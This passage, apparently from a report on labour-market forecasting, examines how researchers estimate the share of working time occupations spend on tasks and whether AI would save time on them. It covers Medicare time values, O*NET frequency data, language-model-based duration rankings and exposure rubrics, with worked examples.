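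Errors also occur outside surgery, and they vary by type of service. *Validating CPT typical times for Medicare office evaluation and management (E/M) services* (2006) compared the guideline times for office visits with times that physicians had reported in a national survey. The guideline times were 9% longer overall, weighted by the mix of visits billed to Medicare in 1997–98, and 32% longer for new patients. The discrepancies were largest for surgeons and dermatologists. The comparison relies on physicians' own reports, and the visits are nearly 30 years old, so the percentages may not apply to visits today.

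Medicare is interested in relative times, much like a forecaster who wants time shares. If every official time were 20% too long, CMS could offset the error by adjusting the conversion factor, and no specialty would gain at another's expense. The MedPAC report notes that overstating the time for one service can lead Medicare to overvalue it and undervalue others.

An official time can also be wrong because it includes work that does not take place. Medicare pays for many operations as a package that includes follow-up visits over the next 10 or 90 days. Suppose the official times allow 60 minutes for an operation and 20 minutes for each of three follow-up visits, or 120 minutes in all. If only one visit takes place, the work takes 80 minutes. The official total is 50% too long, even though the time for each part is correct.

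CMS says in its fact sheet for the *Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026) that several years of data show these visits "are not occurring". The AMA disputes this in its *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026), arguing that the data come from a flawed exercise in which CMS required only some physicians to report the visits. The criticism has some merit, since physicians had to report the visits under a code that brings no payment, and some visits may have happened without being reported.

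CMS and the AMA also disagree about adding times together. When a physician sees a patient and performs a procedure on the same day, CMS thinks some of the work overlaps and Medicare is probably paying for it twice. It proposed paying in full for the most expensive service and half for any others. The AMA replied that the values for the procedures most affected already exclude the work of the visit. According to Kent, in *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*, CMS settled on paying 80% for the less expensive services when a visit is combined with a procedure that has no follow-up period. These percentages are payment rules, and measuring the actual overlap would require timing the two services together and separately.

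### The 2026 efficiency adjustment

For 2026, CMS cut the official times without measuring them again. Its "efficiency adjustment" reduced the work values of most services, and the part of the physician's time spent on the service itself, by 2.5%. CMS explained in a press release, reproduced by CGS Medicare, that some services are likely to become more efficient over time, but services that physicians bill by time, such as office visits and behavioural therapy, are not. Physicians may get faster at scans with practice, for example, but not at 45-minute therapy sessions.

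The adjustment covers 91% of services, according to the AMA's *2026 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Final Rule* (2025). CMS exempted brand new services, maternity care, services on its telehealth list and services billed by time. It plans to repeat the adjustment every three years. The adjustment reduces overall payment by about 1% in most specialties, but family physicians and psychiatrists mostly avoid the reduction.

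CMS got the 2.5% by adding up five years of the productivity adjustments in the Medicare Economic Index, its measure of the cost of running a practice, not by timing physicians. These adjustments reflect productivity across the whole economy. The AMA questions whether an economy-wide figure is appropriate and says the calculation is hard to reproduce because the government keeps revising the underlying data. It also notes that the cut applies to services that physicians were surveyed about within the past year. The argument that the times are out of date is weak for those services, although the surveys may still have overstated them.

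A uniform cut corrects a large error slowly. Suppose an operation has an official time of 60 minutes but really takes 50. If CMS cuts the official time by 2.5% every three years, the first adjustment will reduce it to 58.5 minutes, and it will get close to 50 only at the seventh, in 2044. If another operation has a correct official time of 60 minutes, the same cuts will make that time too short unless surgeons speed up. The ratio between the two official times will stay the same. The adjustment can shift money from procedures to office visits, but it can't correct errors in the relative times of the procedures it covers.

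CMS has since become more critical of the surveys, describing them in its July 2026 fact sheet as "ultimately unreliable surveys with low response rates" that conflict with measured data where such data exist. It also proposed to apply the efficiency adjustment to new or revised services if the committee's recommended values did not already reflect expected gains, according to SIR's *MPFS CY 2027 Proposed Rule Summary and Impact Analysis*. The final rule for 2027, which CMS issued on 4 November 2026, cuts payment rates by 2.31% on average for most physicians, but KFF's *Medicare Physician Payments* (2026) attributes most of this cut to the end of a temporary increase rather than to any change in official times.

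### Which errors cancel

The effect of an error on a time share depends on how it compares with the errors in the job's other tasks:

**recorded share = true share × (1 + error for this task) ÷ (1 + average error)**

Each error here is a fraction of the true time, and the average weights each task by its true time share. If all the errors are equal, the two brackets cancel and the recorded share is correct. This happens when an analyst is equally generous to every task, when the normal pace is too slow by the same proportion for all of them, or when every task gets the same excessive percentage allowance.

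In the comparison of office visits, the guideline times were 32% too long for new patients and 9% too long overall. The formula gives 1.32 ÷ 1.09 = 1.21, so the guideline times would overstate new patients' share of visiting time by about 21%. If new patients actually took 10% of visiting time, their share based on the guideline times would be about 12%.

Errors in standard times affect the estimated exposure of a whole occupation to the extent that they correlate with the tasks' exposure scores. A hypothetical surgeon's 40-hour week consists of 20 hours operating (exposure score 0), 12 seeing patients (0.5) and 8 on records (1).

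| Times used | Operating | Patients | Records | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hours | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.35 |
| All times 25% too long | 25 | 15 | 10 | 0.35 |
| Operating time 25% too long | 25 | 12 | 8 | 0.31 |
| Records time 50% too long | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.41 |
| No time for records | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0.19 |

The largest error in the table comes from leaving a task out. Standard times carry this risk because a company may have none for the less repetitive parts of a job. Outdated times could have the opposite effect. If software has sped up the desk work since the times were set, the shares will be too high for tasks done on a computer, which often have high exposure scores.

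Random errors in task times are less of a concern. If they are unrelated to the exposure scores, they will partly offset one another across a job's many tasks. Errors caused by incentives are less likely to offset one another, because they tend to be largest in the tasks that determine someone's pay.

Errors in standard times distort estimates of time saved, even if the error is the same percentage for every task. Suppose a task really takes 8 minutes but its standard time is 10. If a company introduces AI and then times the task at 8 minutes, it might report a saving of 20%, although the AI has saved nothing. To avoid this, the company has to time the work both with and without AI instead of relying on the standard.

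When forecasters use time as a predictor, an error of the same proportion in every duration leaves the order of the tasks unchanged but makes an AI system's time horizon too long or too short by that proportion. A 25% error would matter little for tasks that range from a minute to a day, though the human times in AI benchmarks also have errors.

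## Estimating how working time divides among an occupation's tasks

To estimate the share of working time a task takes up, we need to know how often workers do it and how long it takes each time. O\*NET has only the frequency. Its task ratings cover 911 occupations, and standard times exist for only a small part of the work in them. Without measured durations, researchers have assumed that all the tasks in an occupation take equally long, asked a language model how many hours workers spend on each task, or asked a language model only which tasks take longer. Their results conflict on whether the tasks workers do most often also take up most of their time.

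### The claims clerk's time share

Suppose the claims clerk processes 20 simple claims a day. At 4.40 minutes of normal time each, the claims take 88 minutes. An eight-hour day with an hour of breaks and other lost time leaves 420 minutes for work, so simple claims fill 88 ÷ 420 = 21% of the clerk's working time.

Using the standard time of 4.93 minutes per claim gives 98.6 ÷ 420 = 23%. This is too high because it counts breaks twice, since the standard time includes an allowance for breaks that the 420-minute day has already left out. Dividing by the whole paid day instead gives 98.6 ÷ 480 = 21%.

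Companies differ in which breaks the allowance covers. King Saud University keeps scheduled breaks, such as lunch and paid rest breaks of about 15 minutes, separate from the allowance for personal time, fatigue and delays. The US Department of Labor includes breaks in the allowance, along with clean-up time and time spent waiting for materials. A forecaster using standard times under the university's convention should subtract scheduled breaks from the day but keep the time that the allowance covers.

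To estimate time shares, a forecaster needs the clerk's observed time of 4.00 minutes per claim. The analyst raised that figure to a normal time of 4.40 minutes because the clerk seemed fast. At 4.00 minutes, 20 claims take 80 minutes, or 19% of the day. A performance rating helps a company set a fair target, but a time share describes how people actually spend the day. Dividing one task's normal time by a day measured on the clock would leave the rating in the result. If the clerk was unusually fast, the remedy is to time more clerks.

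O\*NET's frequencies are a problem here too. Its top band, "Hourly or more", covers both a clerk who processes eight claims a day and one who processes 20. A forecaster who read the band as once per working hour would count seven claims in a seven-hour day. At 4.40 minutes each, those claims would fill 7% of the day, about a third of the correct figure for the clerk who processes 20. Even with perfect durations, the forecaster would therefore still need counts from company records.

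### Assuming equal durations

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, estimate shares from O\*NET's frequency answers alone. O\*NET asks workers whether a task is part of their job, and only those who say yes report how often they do it. Bouquet and Sheffi convert the answers into occurrences per year:

| Answer | Occurrences per year |
|---|---|
| Not part of the job | 0 |
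| Yearly or less | 1 |
| More than yearly | 4 |
| More than monthly | 24 |
| More than weekly | 104 |
| Daily | 260 |
| Several times daily | 780 |
| Hourly or more | 2,080 |

They then average over all the workers in the occupation, including those who never do the task. Suppose 40% of workers do a task daily, 40% do it more than weekly and 20% never do it. The average is 0.4 × 260 + 0.4 × 104 = 146 times a year. The share is:

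**task share = occurrences of the task per year ÷ occurrences of all the occupation's tasks per year**

This equals the time share if every task in the occupation takes the same time. By these shares, the top three tasks make up about 31% of the work in an average occupation. Bouquet and Sheffi also combine the shares with employment, pay and existing exposure labels. Software built around a language model could greatly speed up tasks that make up 42% of labour. Those tasks make up 51% of the wage bill, because better-paid workers do more of them.

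The equal-duration assumption produces some odd results. Farm labour contractors supply tools to their workers about 142 times a year and direct and transport workers to work sites about 116 times. The assumption therefore implies that contractors spend 7.3% of their time supplying tools and 5.9% directing and transporting workers, although driving a crew to a field surely takes longer than handing out tools.

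Bouquet and Sheffi accept that their method may underweight rare, long tasks, but they argue that frequency matters more than duration. Their frequency weights run from 1 to 2,080, and they think it unlikely that one task takes more than ten times as long as another. To test the assumption, they recalculated the shares as if each nonroutine task took two or five times as long as a routine one. The original shares explained 86% of the variation in the new ones at twice the duration and 56% at five times.

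This is a mild test, because it assigns one duration to all nonroutine tasks and another to all routine tasks. Real durations vary much more. An 80-hour audit takes 960 times as long as a five-minute invoice. Real frequencies also vary less within an occupation than the range of weights implies, because each is an average of different workers' answers. The farm labour contractor's most frequent task, supervising workers, occurs only four times as often as the least frequent. If the least frequent task took more than four times as long as supervising, it would fill more of the year.

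Bouquet and Sheffi also tried other frequency weights. A compressed set, in which an hourly task counts as much as 100 yearly ones instead of 2,080, gave nearly the same shares (R² = 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement). A set based on a 365-day year agreed less well (R² = 0.67). This is hard to explain, because those weights are 1.4 to 1.5 times the originals for every band from "more than weekly" up, and multiplying all the weights by one number leaves the shares unchanged. They attribute the difference to the weekly and monthly weights, but those seem to have changed too little to cause it.

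Bouquet and Sheffi compared the shares with wages as an outside check. Workers earn about 6% more per hour for each standard deviation increase in how concentrated their occupation is on a few tasks. When the researchers measured concentration with O\*NET's importance ratings instead, the association was negative. So the frequency-based shares contain some information that importance ratings do not, but we cannot tell from wages whether the shares match the hours anyone actually works.

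An earlier application shows how much can depend on the assumption. *Estimating the Task Content of Work* (Bouquet, Bagnoli and Sheffi, 2025) covers 11 occupations, with about 2.2 million US workers, in intralogistics, the handling of goods inside warehouses, distribution centres and factories. It estimates that the activities most exposed to AI and robots take up the work of about 367,000 full-time employees. One activity, marking materials or objects for identification, accounts for 122,000 of these, or a third. If marking an item takes only a third as long as the average task, the total falls to roughly 300,000. The published confidence intervals reflect only the sampling error in the surveys, so they do not cover this kind of error. Bouquet and colleagues suggest replacing the assumption with real data on durations.

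### Asking a language model for hours

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) uses Claude, the company's AI model, to estimate what fraction of their time workers spend on each O\*NET task. It estimates that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code and 15% analysing and rewriting programs.

In the Anthropic prompt, the researchers give Claude an occupation's title and full list of tasks, and ask how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. They add that the hours need not sum to 40, because they will rescale them afterwards. Rescaling can hide mistakes because the shares will add up to 100% even if Claude misjudged some tasks more than others.

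Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a model directly how long one instance of each task takes. When they multiplied the answers by O\*NET's frequencies, the tasks added up to more hours than people work.

Anthropic tested Claude's estimates of how long a particular piece of work would take a person, but no test compared its estimates of weekly hours with how workers actually spend their week. Claude's answers hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question. On 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times, the rank correlation between Claude's estimates and the actual times was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. This is a respectable result, since Claude saw only the title and description of each task while the developers knew the code. But Claude overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If it does the same with weekly hours, its time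 shares will be too equal.

Anthropic also used Claude to estimate task durations from 100,000 real conversations. By these estimates, the work in a conversation would take a person about 1.4 hours on average without AI, and Claude reduces that time by about 80%. Neither figure shows what share of an occupation's working time a task takes up. The conversations include only work that people chose to bring to a chatbot, and the estimated saving doesn't account for any time they later spent checking or correcting the result.

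### Ranking durations and solving for them

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that a language model can correctly rank two tasks by duration, even if it cannot accurately estimate how long either takes. They work out the durations from the ranking, the frequency of each task and the length of the working day.

The researchers first convert O\*NET's answers about task frequency into instances per day. "Hourly or more" counts as seven, "several times daily" as two and "daily" as one, with fractions for rarer tasks. They then use OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to compare every pair of tasks in an occupation by how long a single instance takes. They discard pairs rated equal or left undecided, and those where the model gave its answer a probability below 70%. A voting method that rewards tasks for each comparison they win then combines the remaining answers into one ranking. Doing this for 876 occupations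 cost $250.

The last step is a linear program, a standard technique for finding the best values of several unknowns within given limits. Let f be the average number of times a day workers do a task, and w the unknown hours for one instance. For each occupation, the program chooses the values of w that

**maximise (w of the top-ranked task − w of the bottom-ranked task)**

subject to three constraints:

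- **sum over all tasks of (f × w) = 7 hours**
- **w of each task ≥ w of the next task in the ranking + ε**
- **w of every task ≥ 0**

The first constraint makes the tasks add up to a seven-hour day. The researchers use seven hours instead of eight to leave room for breaks and for work missing from O\*NET's list. The second keeps the durations in the order of the ranking, with a gap of at least ε between neighbours. Many sets of durations could satisfy both constraints, so the researchers pick the one with the largest difference between the longest and shortest tasks, reasoning that task durations vary widely in most occupations. A task's time share is then f × w ÷ 7.

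The lift technician from the earlier example makes two repairs, writes two reports and places four orders for parts in an eight-hour day. The ranking is correct, with repairs taking the longest and orders the least time. The table gives the program's answers for this technician at different values of ε, with the budget set to eight hours. The last column applies the earlier exposure scores of 0 for repairs, 1 for reports and 0.5 for orders.

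| | One repair | One report | One order | Time shares | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True durations | 180 min | 30 min | 15 min | 75%, 12.5%, 12.5% | 0.19 |
| ε = 6 min | 234 min | 6 min | 0 min | 97.5%, 2.5%, 0% | 0.03 |
| ε = 60 min | 180 min | 60 min | 0 min | 75%, 25%, 0% | 0.25 |
| ε = 80 min | 160 min | 80 min | 0 min | 67%, 33%, 0% | 0.33 |

With a small ε, the program gives nearly the whole day to repairs, because that maximizes the difference between the longest and shortest tasks. With ε at 80 minutes, the constraints only just fit into the day, and the durations rise in equal steps of 80 minutes whatever the real times are. The order for parts gets no time in any of the three solutions. The example is extreme because real occupations have more than three tasks, but it clearly shows that estimates based on the ranking alone depend heavily on ε.

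Above 80 minutes, the technician's constraints have no solution. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had this problem with 64% of real occupations. For these, they removed ranking constraints one task at a time, starting with the shortest task, until a solution existed. The remaining constraints probably leave little room for the durations to vary, so the durations of the tasks still in the ranking would increase in nearly equal steps.

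The definition of an instance also causes problems for long tasks. In the prompt given to the model, a day's progress counts as one instance if a task, such as writing a book, takes several sessions. An accountant who does one 80-hour audit a year would probably report it to O\*NET as yearly, but it is about ten instances by the prompt's definition.

### What time weights change

Weighting by these shares lowers the exposure of most occupations but raises it for the most exposed. The comparison is with the usual weights for core and supplemental tasks:

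| Occupation | Exposed share, usual weights | Exposed share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Forest and conservation workers | 29% | 4% |
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Insurance claims clerks | 80% | 68% |
| Bookkeeping clerks | 76% | 80% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |
| Judicial law clerks | 39% | 91% |

Forest workers spend most of their time operating machinery, cutting trees and maintaining campsites, and little on the tasks exposed to AI, such as keeping tallies of trees. Actuaries, by contrast, spend most of their day analysing statistics and calculating premiums, which are exposed tasks. Many of their listed tasks that AI could not do, such as negotiating terms or testifying before public agencies, are occasional.

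Time weights considerably change the list of the 25 most exposed occupations, which newspapers and government reports have often cited. Eleven occupations drop out, nine of them in clerical work or customer service, and analytical ones such as actuaries, economists and statisticians replace them. Bookkeeping clerks, brokerage clerks, desktop publishers and information security engineers drop out even though their scores rise, because other occupations' scores rise more. The score needed for 25th place increases from 73% to 87%.

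The large changes are more reliable than the exact membership of the list. To see how tightly the constraints determine the time shares, the researchers looked for the set that differed most from the published one while still satisfying the constraints. On average, the difference was about as large as moving one hour of a seven-hour day from one task to another, or 15% of the day. If an hour of a massage therapist's day moved to exposed tasks, the exposed share would still be about 30%, well below 44%. But telemarketers missed the top 25 by less than one percentage point. The researchers also tried the most equal shares that satisfied the constraints, which made little difference to overall exposure. Neither check tests the ranking or the choice of ε.

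### How well the estimates hold up

To check the ranking, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recruited human resources managers, lawyers, secretaries, software developers and customer service representatives. They kept 10 or 11 people in each occupation after removing those who failed attention and comprehension checks. The workers compared pairs of tasks, as the model had done, and could then correct the ranking derived from their answers.

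Agreement between the workers' combined ranking and the program's, measured by Kendall's τ, ranged from 0.50 to 0.66. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, 0.50 means the two rankings put three-quarters of all pairs in the same order. The result for customer service representatives narrowly missed statistical significance. Individual workers agreed with the combined ranking about as well as the program did, so a better ranking may not be possible unless the occupations are defined more narrowly.

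The workers ranked tasks but did not estimate how many minutes each one takes. A lawyer may agree that drafting a contract takes longer than answering a client's call, but the time shares depend on whether it takes three times as long or thirty times as long. Workers in all five occupations also work mainly at desks or on the telephone, so the study offers no direct evidence about forest workers or massage therapists.

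The researchers also compared their time shares with Anthropic's and found a rank correlation of 0.55. They had chosen the 70% cut-off for the model's answers partly by checking which of four values agreed best with Anthropic's estimates. With only four values to choose from, this probably inflated the correlation slightly. A more serious limitation is that both sets of estimates come from language models, which may share misconceptions about how people spend their day.

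Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that their shares are somewhat more equal than Anthropic's, because an extra hour in Anthropic's estimates goes with less than an extra hour in theirs. But this also happens when two sets of estimates are only weakly correlated. Their figures (a slope of 5.29 hours and an R² of 0.24) imply that their shares are about one and a half times as spread out as Anthropic's, which would fit Claude's tendency to overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones.

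The most important disagreement is over whether a task's frequency indicates its share of working time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues find almost no relation between ranking tasks by frequency alone and ranking them by time share. The two rankings were significantly correlated in only 131 of 876 occupations, and the average correlation in those 131 was negative, at −0.32. O\*NET's importance ratings were significantly correlated with time share more often, in 504 occupations. If this is right, Bouquet and Sheffi's shares are a poor guide to time, and in some occupations they are negatively correlated with it.

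Each result depends heavily on its assumptions. Bouquet and Sheffi set all durations equal and then allow them to differ by a factor of about five, so frequency largely determines the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues force a minimum gap between durations and let the shortest tasks take no time, so their assumptions give duration a large role. It is plausible that frequent tasks are usually short, as with the technician's orders for parts, which would weaken the link between frequency and time. Neither group measured the real durations needed to tell by how much. Timing the main tasks in a few dozen occupations would do more to answer that question than using another language model.

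### Differences between workers

All three methods produce one set of shares per occupation, but people with the same job title can spend their days very differently. Some claims clerks answer the telephone all day, while others only enter data. Up to a third of the people in an occupation may never do a given core task.

An average share is still useful for estimating average exposure. Suppose half of an insurer's clerks have 20% of their time exposed and the other half have 90%. The average of 55% is correct, and so is an estimate of total exposed hours based on it. But a forecaster who applied the average to every clerk would conclude that all of them have more than half of their time exposed, when only half of them do.

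Differences between workers can also distort estimates of the average time spent on a task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues multiply a task's average frequency by its duration for a typical worker, which is correct only if frequency and duration are uncorrelated across workers. Suppose one clerk processes 30 claims a day at 3 minutes each and another processes 10 at 6 minutes each. They spend 90 and 60 minutes on claims, or 75 on average. Multiplying the average frequency (20) by the average duration (4.5 minutes) gives 90 minutes, which is 20% too high. A company that averages its clerks' times per claim can make the same mistake, but can avoid it by adding up the hours each clerk spends on claims.

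A survey could ask workers how many hours they spend on each task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues decided against checking their shares this way because they could not have separated errors in the estimates from real differences between workers. But a survey with enough respondents would measure those differences, which a language model asked about a "typical worker" cannot do. Workers can misremember how they spent their time, as the surveys of surgeons show, so the best check would survey workers and also observe some of them.

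Time shares also change as people adopt AI. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who writes reports faster with AI but still must travel to every property, so inspections take up a larger share of the job. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prompted the model to assume that workers have no generative AI. Their shares therefore suit estimates of exposure before adoption, but will become less accurate for occupations that already use AI heavily.

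### Where standard times could help

Standard times could replace the weakest input to these methods, the size of the differences between durations. Once the analyst has removed the allowance and, if possible, the performance rating from a task's standard time, the linear program could easily use the result as a fixed value of w for that task. In the technician's case, two measured durations are enough. If a report takes 30 minutes and an order 15, the two reports and four orders fill two hours of the eight-hour day. The two repairs must then take three hours each, and the value of ε no longer affects the estimate.

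For an occupation with 20 tasks, measuring a few durations would show whether the model's equal steps are realistic, though it would not determine the remaining durations. Forecasters could also use the measurements to test Bouquet and Sheffi's belief that durations rarely differ by more than a factor of ten.

Standard times exist mainly for repetitive physical work, including work in assembly plants, shipyards and warehouses. *The Eight-Hour Workday* (Kaitz and Miller, 1991) discusses how to set allowances at the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, which are needed because "no industrial operator can be fully productive for an entire shift". *Defining Allowances*, a manual page from the software company Infor, explains how to add allowances to the performance standards for individual operations and elements, for example according to the weight a worker has handled. Bouquet and colleagues had to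 assume that marking a box in a warehouse takes as long as moving a load, but a few large warehouse operators could probably replace that assumption with data they already have.

Usable standard times also exist for some clerical work, and Medicare has official times for physicians' work, though these contain the errors already described. But actuaries, economists and judicial law clerks, whose exposure rises most when researchers weight tasks by time, do work that is too varied for standard times. For these occupations, forecasters would need work sampling, diaries or software logs, which record how people divide their time without requiring them to work by a prescribed method.

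## Judging whether AI would save time on a task

A task's exposure score usually reflects whether AI could at least halve the time a person needs for the task without lowering the quality of the result. Researchers mostly rely on judgement, often a language model's, instead of timing people. Some assess the whole task at once, while others split it into steps and estimate the time saved on each. Timed trials cover only a few kinds of work, and participants in one of the most careful trials were wrong about whether AI would make them faster or slower.

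### The halving test

Eloundou and colleagues introduced the test in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-4 to sort O\*NET tasks into four classes. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, set out the classes and their scores:

| Class | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI could not halve the time | 0 |
| E1 | A general-purpose AI system could halve it | 1 |
| E2 | AI could halve it only with further software or integration | 0.5 |
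| E3 | AI could halve it only if it could also interpret images | 0.5 |

GPT-4 put 13.5% of tasks in E1 and 41.4% in E2 or E3, which leaves about 45% in E0. The score of 0.5 gives half credit when the time saving depends on software that someone would first have to build around the AI model.

These scores are not percentages of time saved. A 30-minute report scores 0 if AI cuts it to 16 minutes and 1 if AI cuts it to 14. Occupations with the same score can also differ in how much time AI could save. If a worker spends half the week on E1 tasks and half on E0 tasks, the occupation scores 0.5, and AI could save at least a quarter of the week now. An occupation made up entirely of E2 tasks also scores 0.5, but by this test AI would save nothing until the software exists, and at least half the week afterwards.

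To apply the test properly to a claims clerk's calculation of a payment, a rater would need to know how long the calculation takes now, how long it takes with AI (including checking), and how often each method produces a wrong amount. O\*NET has none of these figures. GPT-4 had only its general knowledge to use, and Eloundou and colleagues did not require it to give reasons that others could inspect. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, note that GPT-4's predictions agreed closely with a survey of 70 AI experts. This is some evidence that the labels are not arbitrary, but the experts were also giving opinions and could have made the same mistakes as GPT-4.

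### Credit for software that does not exist yet

Mouchel and colleagues redid the labels to test how much the results depend on choices within the method. Seven language models from six developers each rated all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET. The prompt asked them to consider a current AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software through the worker's own accounts, but has no connection to a company's internal systems.

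The models rated every task twice, once with extra context and once without. The context included up to five passages from news articles and research abstracts about AI, and six facts about the occupation, such as how often people in it talk face to face. It also included instructions to split the task into two to five subtasks, find the bottleneck that dominates the task's time, and base the label on that.

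The bottleneck rule stops a minor step that AI does well from making a whole task look exposed. But it only approximates the halving test. Suppose the longest subtask takes 40% of the time and AI cannot help with it, but AI can do all the rest. The saving is 60%, which passes the test, but the rule gives E0. Or suppose the longest subtask takes 60% of the time and AI halves it, but cannot help with anything else. The saving is only 30%, but the rule gives E1. Measured subtask times would give the right answer in both cases. The models had no measured times, so they had to estimate even which subtask was longest.

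With the context, six of the seven models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 had. The models differed most from GPT-4 on E2 and E3, where they put between 12% and 24% of tasks, compared with GPT-4's 41.4%. Some of the software that was hypothetical in 2023 now exists, so tasks should move from E2 to E1. But the average score implies that the models put roughly 60% of tasks in E0, so many tasks must have moved to E0 instead.

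How much this matters depends on how much credit integration-dependent exposure gets. Mouchel and colleagues varied this credit from 0 to 1 and counted the US workers in occupations that score above 0.5. They also made a version of the new index that weights the seven models to fit observed use of Anthropic's Claude.

| Credit for E2 and E3 | GPT-4 labels (millions of workers) | Seven models | Seven models, fitted to Claude use |
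|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same GPT-4 labels, the exposed share of the workforce is about 4% or 57%, depending on how much credit E2 work gets, which nobody measured. The cut-off at 0.5 exaggerates the change, because a whole occupation crosses it at once. An occupation with 30% of its work in E1, 50% in E2 and 20% in E0 scores 0.30 if E2 gets no credit, 0.55 with half credit and 0.80 with full credit. If the occupation has 100,000 workers, the number counted as exposed jumps from 0 to 100,000 at some point between no credit and half credit.

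Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit to give, because the answer depends on what the index is for. That is right for an index of what AI could do today. But a forecaster with a particular year in mind has a more definite question, which is how likely it is that the software will exist and employers will have installed it by then. Evidence about how fast companies build such software would help answer it.

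Some occupations' scores also changed a great deal. In the version fitted to Claude use, court reporters fall from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rise from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. The occupations that fall most involve physical work or live interaction, and those that rise most involve analysis and documents. Court reporters are hard to judge with any test based on time. A hearing lasts as long with AI as without it, so AI cannot halve the reporter's time if the reporter still has to be there. If a court lets software make the record alone, AI saves all of the reporter's time in the hearing. The two scores may differ because the raters made different assumptions about this, and timing a reporter would not show which assumption is right.

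The new scores also have weaknesses. The seven models are fairly small but were used to judge what much larger ones can do, which may have made their labels too cautious. Fitting the index to Claude use gave the most cautious model about half the weight. Nobody with experience of the occupations checked the labels. Mouchel and colleagues also combine the tasks using Bouquet and Sheffi's shares, which assume equal durations.

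### Splitting tasks into subtasks

Many O\*NET tasks combine work that AI does well with work it does badly. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, give the example of preparing a tax return, which involves gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. They had a language model split 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks, about five per task, and assign each subtask a share of the task's time.

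Three other language models then rated every subtask. They estimated how much of the subtask's time AI could save, whether AI could complete it to a professional standard without a person, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgement. Each task's score is the average of these ratings, weighted by each subtask's share of the task's time. The models repeated the ratings for four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded chatbots to the agents of 2026.

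This method drops the all-or-nothing threshold, so a 40% saving counts as 40%. But the result can depend heavily on the shares. The savings and both sets of shares in this table are hypothetical:

| Part of preparing a tax return | Time AI saves | Shares A | Shares B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 30% | 15% | 30% |
| Compute taxable income | 80% | 25% | 10% |
| Enter data | 80% | 30% | 15% |
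| Review the return | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| Talk to the client | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Authorise submission | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| **Whole task** | | **56% saved** | **38% saved** |

Both sets of shares look plausible. The first might fit a preparer with well-organised clients, and the second a preparer without them. Although the raters agree about every subtask, the task would pass the halving test with the first set and fail it with the second.

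Dominski and colleagues use the same subtasks and shares for every model and every stage, so that changes in the scores come only from the ratings. This is sensible, but the changes will still be inaccurate if the shares are wrong. If the time AI saves on computing taxable income rises from 20% to 80%, the saving on the whole task rises by 15 percentage points with shares A and by 6 with shares B. Using three models as raters may average out some mistakes in the ratings, but it doesn't correct mistakes in the shares, which all come from one model.

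Splitting a task into parts probably helps a rater notice the parts that AI cannot do, and "enter the data" is easier to judge than "prepare a return". But splitting adds no observations of working time, because the 19,281 unsplit tasks included none and the 99,157 time shares are invented.

The two sets of ratings by Mouchel and colleagues offer some indirect evidence. Adding the context, which included the instruction to split, cut the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311. It did not make the models better at telling physical tasks from non-physical ones. The chance that a randomly chosen non-physical task scored higher than a physical one was 91.5% without the context and 88.5% with it. The context also included the passages and the facts about the occupation, so we cannot tell what the splitting did by itself. Still, the result suggests that asking models for more detailed reasoning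 can lower their scores without improving how well they distinguish between tasks.

A time study would measure each element's share of the time a task takes. In the simple insurance claim, entering the invoice lines took 22.5% of the observed time and calculating the payment took 17.5%. Companies that keep element times for clerical work could compare the measured shares with a language model's estimates for the same elements. If the two agreed closely for a few hundred elements, forecasters would have some reason to trust the model's other estimates.

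### Simulated workers

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to simulate a worker. For each task, the simulated worker lists the steps and estimates how long each takes now and how much of that time a chatbot would save. The researchers add up the savings, repeat the simulation three times and take the median.

By this method, AI could save at least a quarter of the time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. When the researchers instead used an updated version of the rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, the figure was 68.7%. Neither figure is comparable with a count of tasks that pass the halving test, because the threshold here is a quarter of the time.

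One of their examples is a restaurant host taking and recording reservations. The estimated time saving is 80–100% under the rubric and 0–25% in the simulation. In the simulation's reasoning, a chatbot would help a lot with updating the waiting list and calling people back if someone connected it to the restaurant's system, but hardly at all on its own. Much of the disagreement is again about whether to count savings that depend on this kind of integration. Wan and colleagues find that privacy rules and companies' own software systems are among the main obstacles to larger savings, apart from inherent limits such as physical work.

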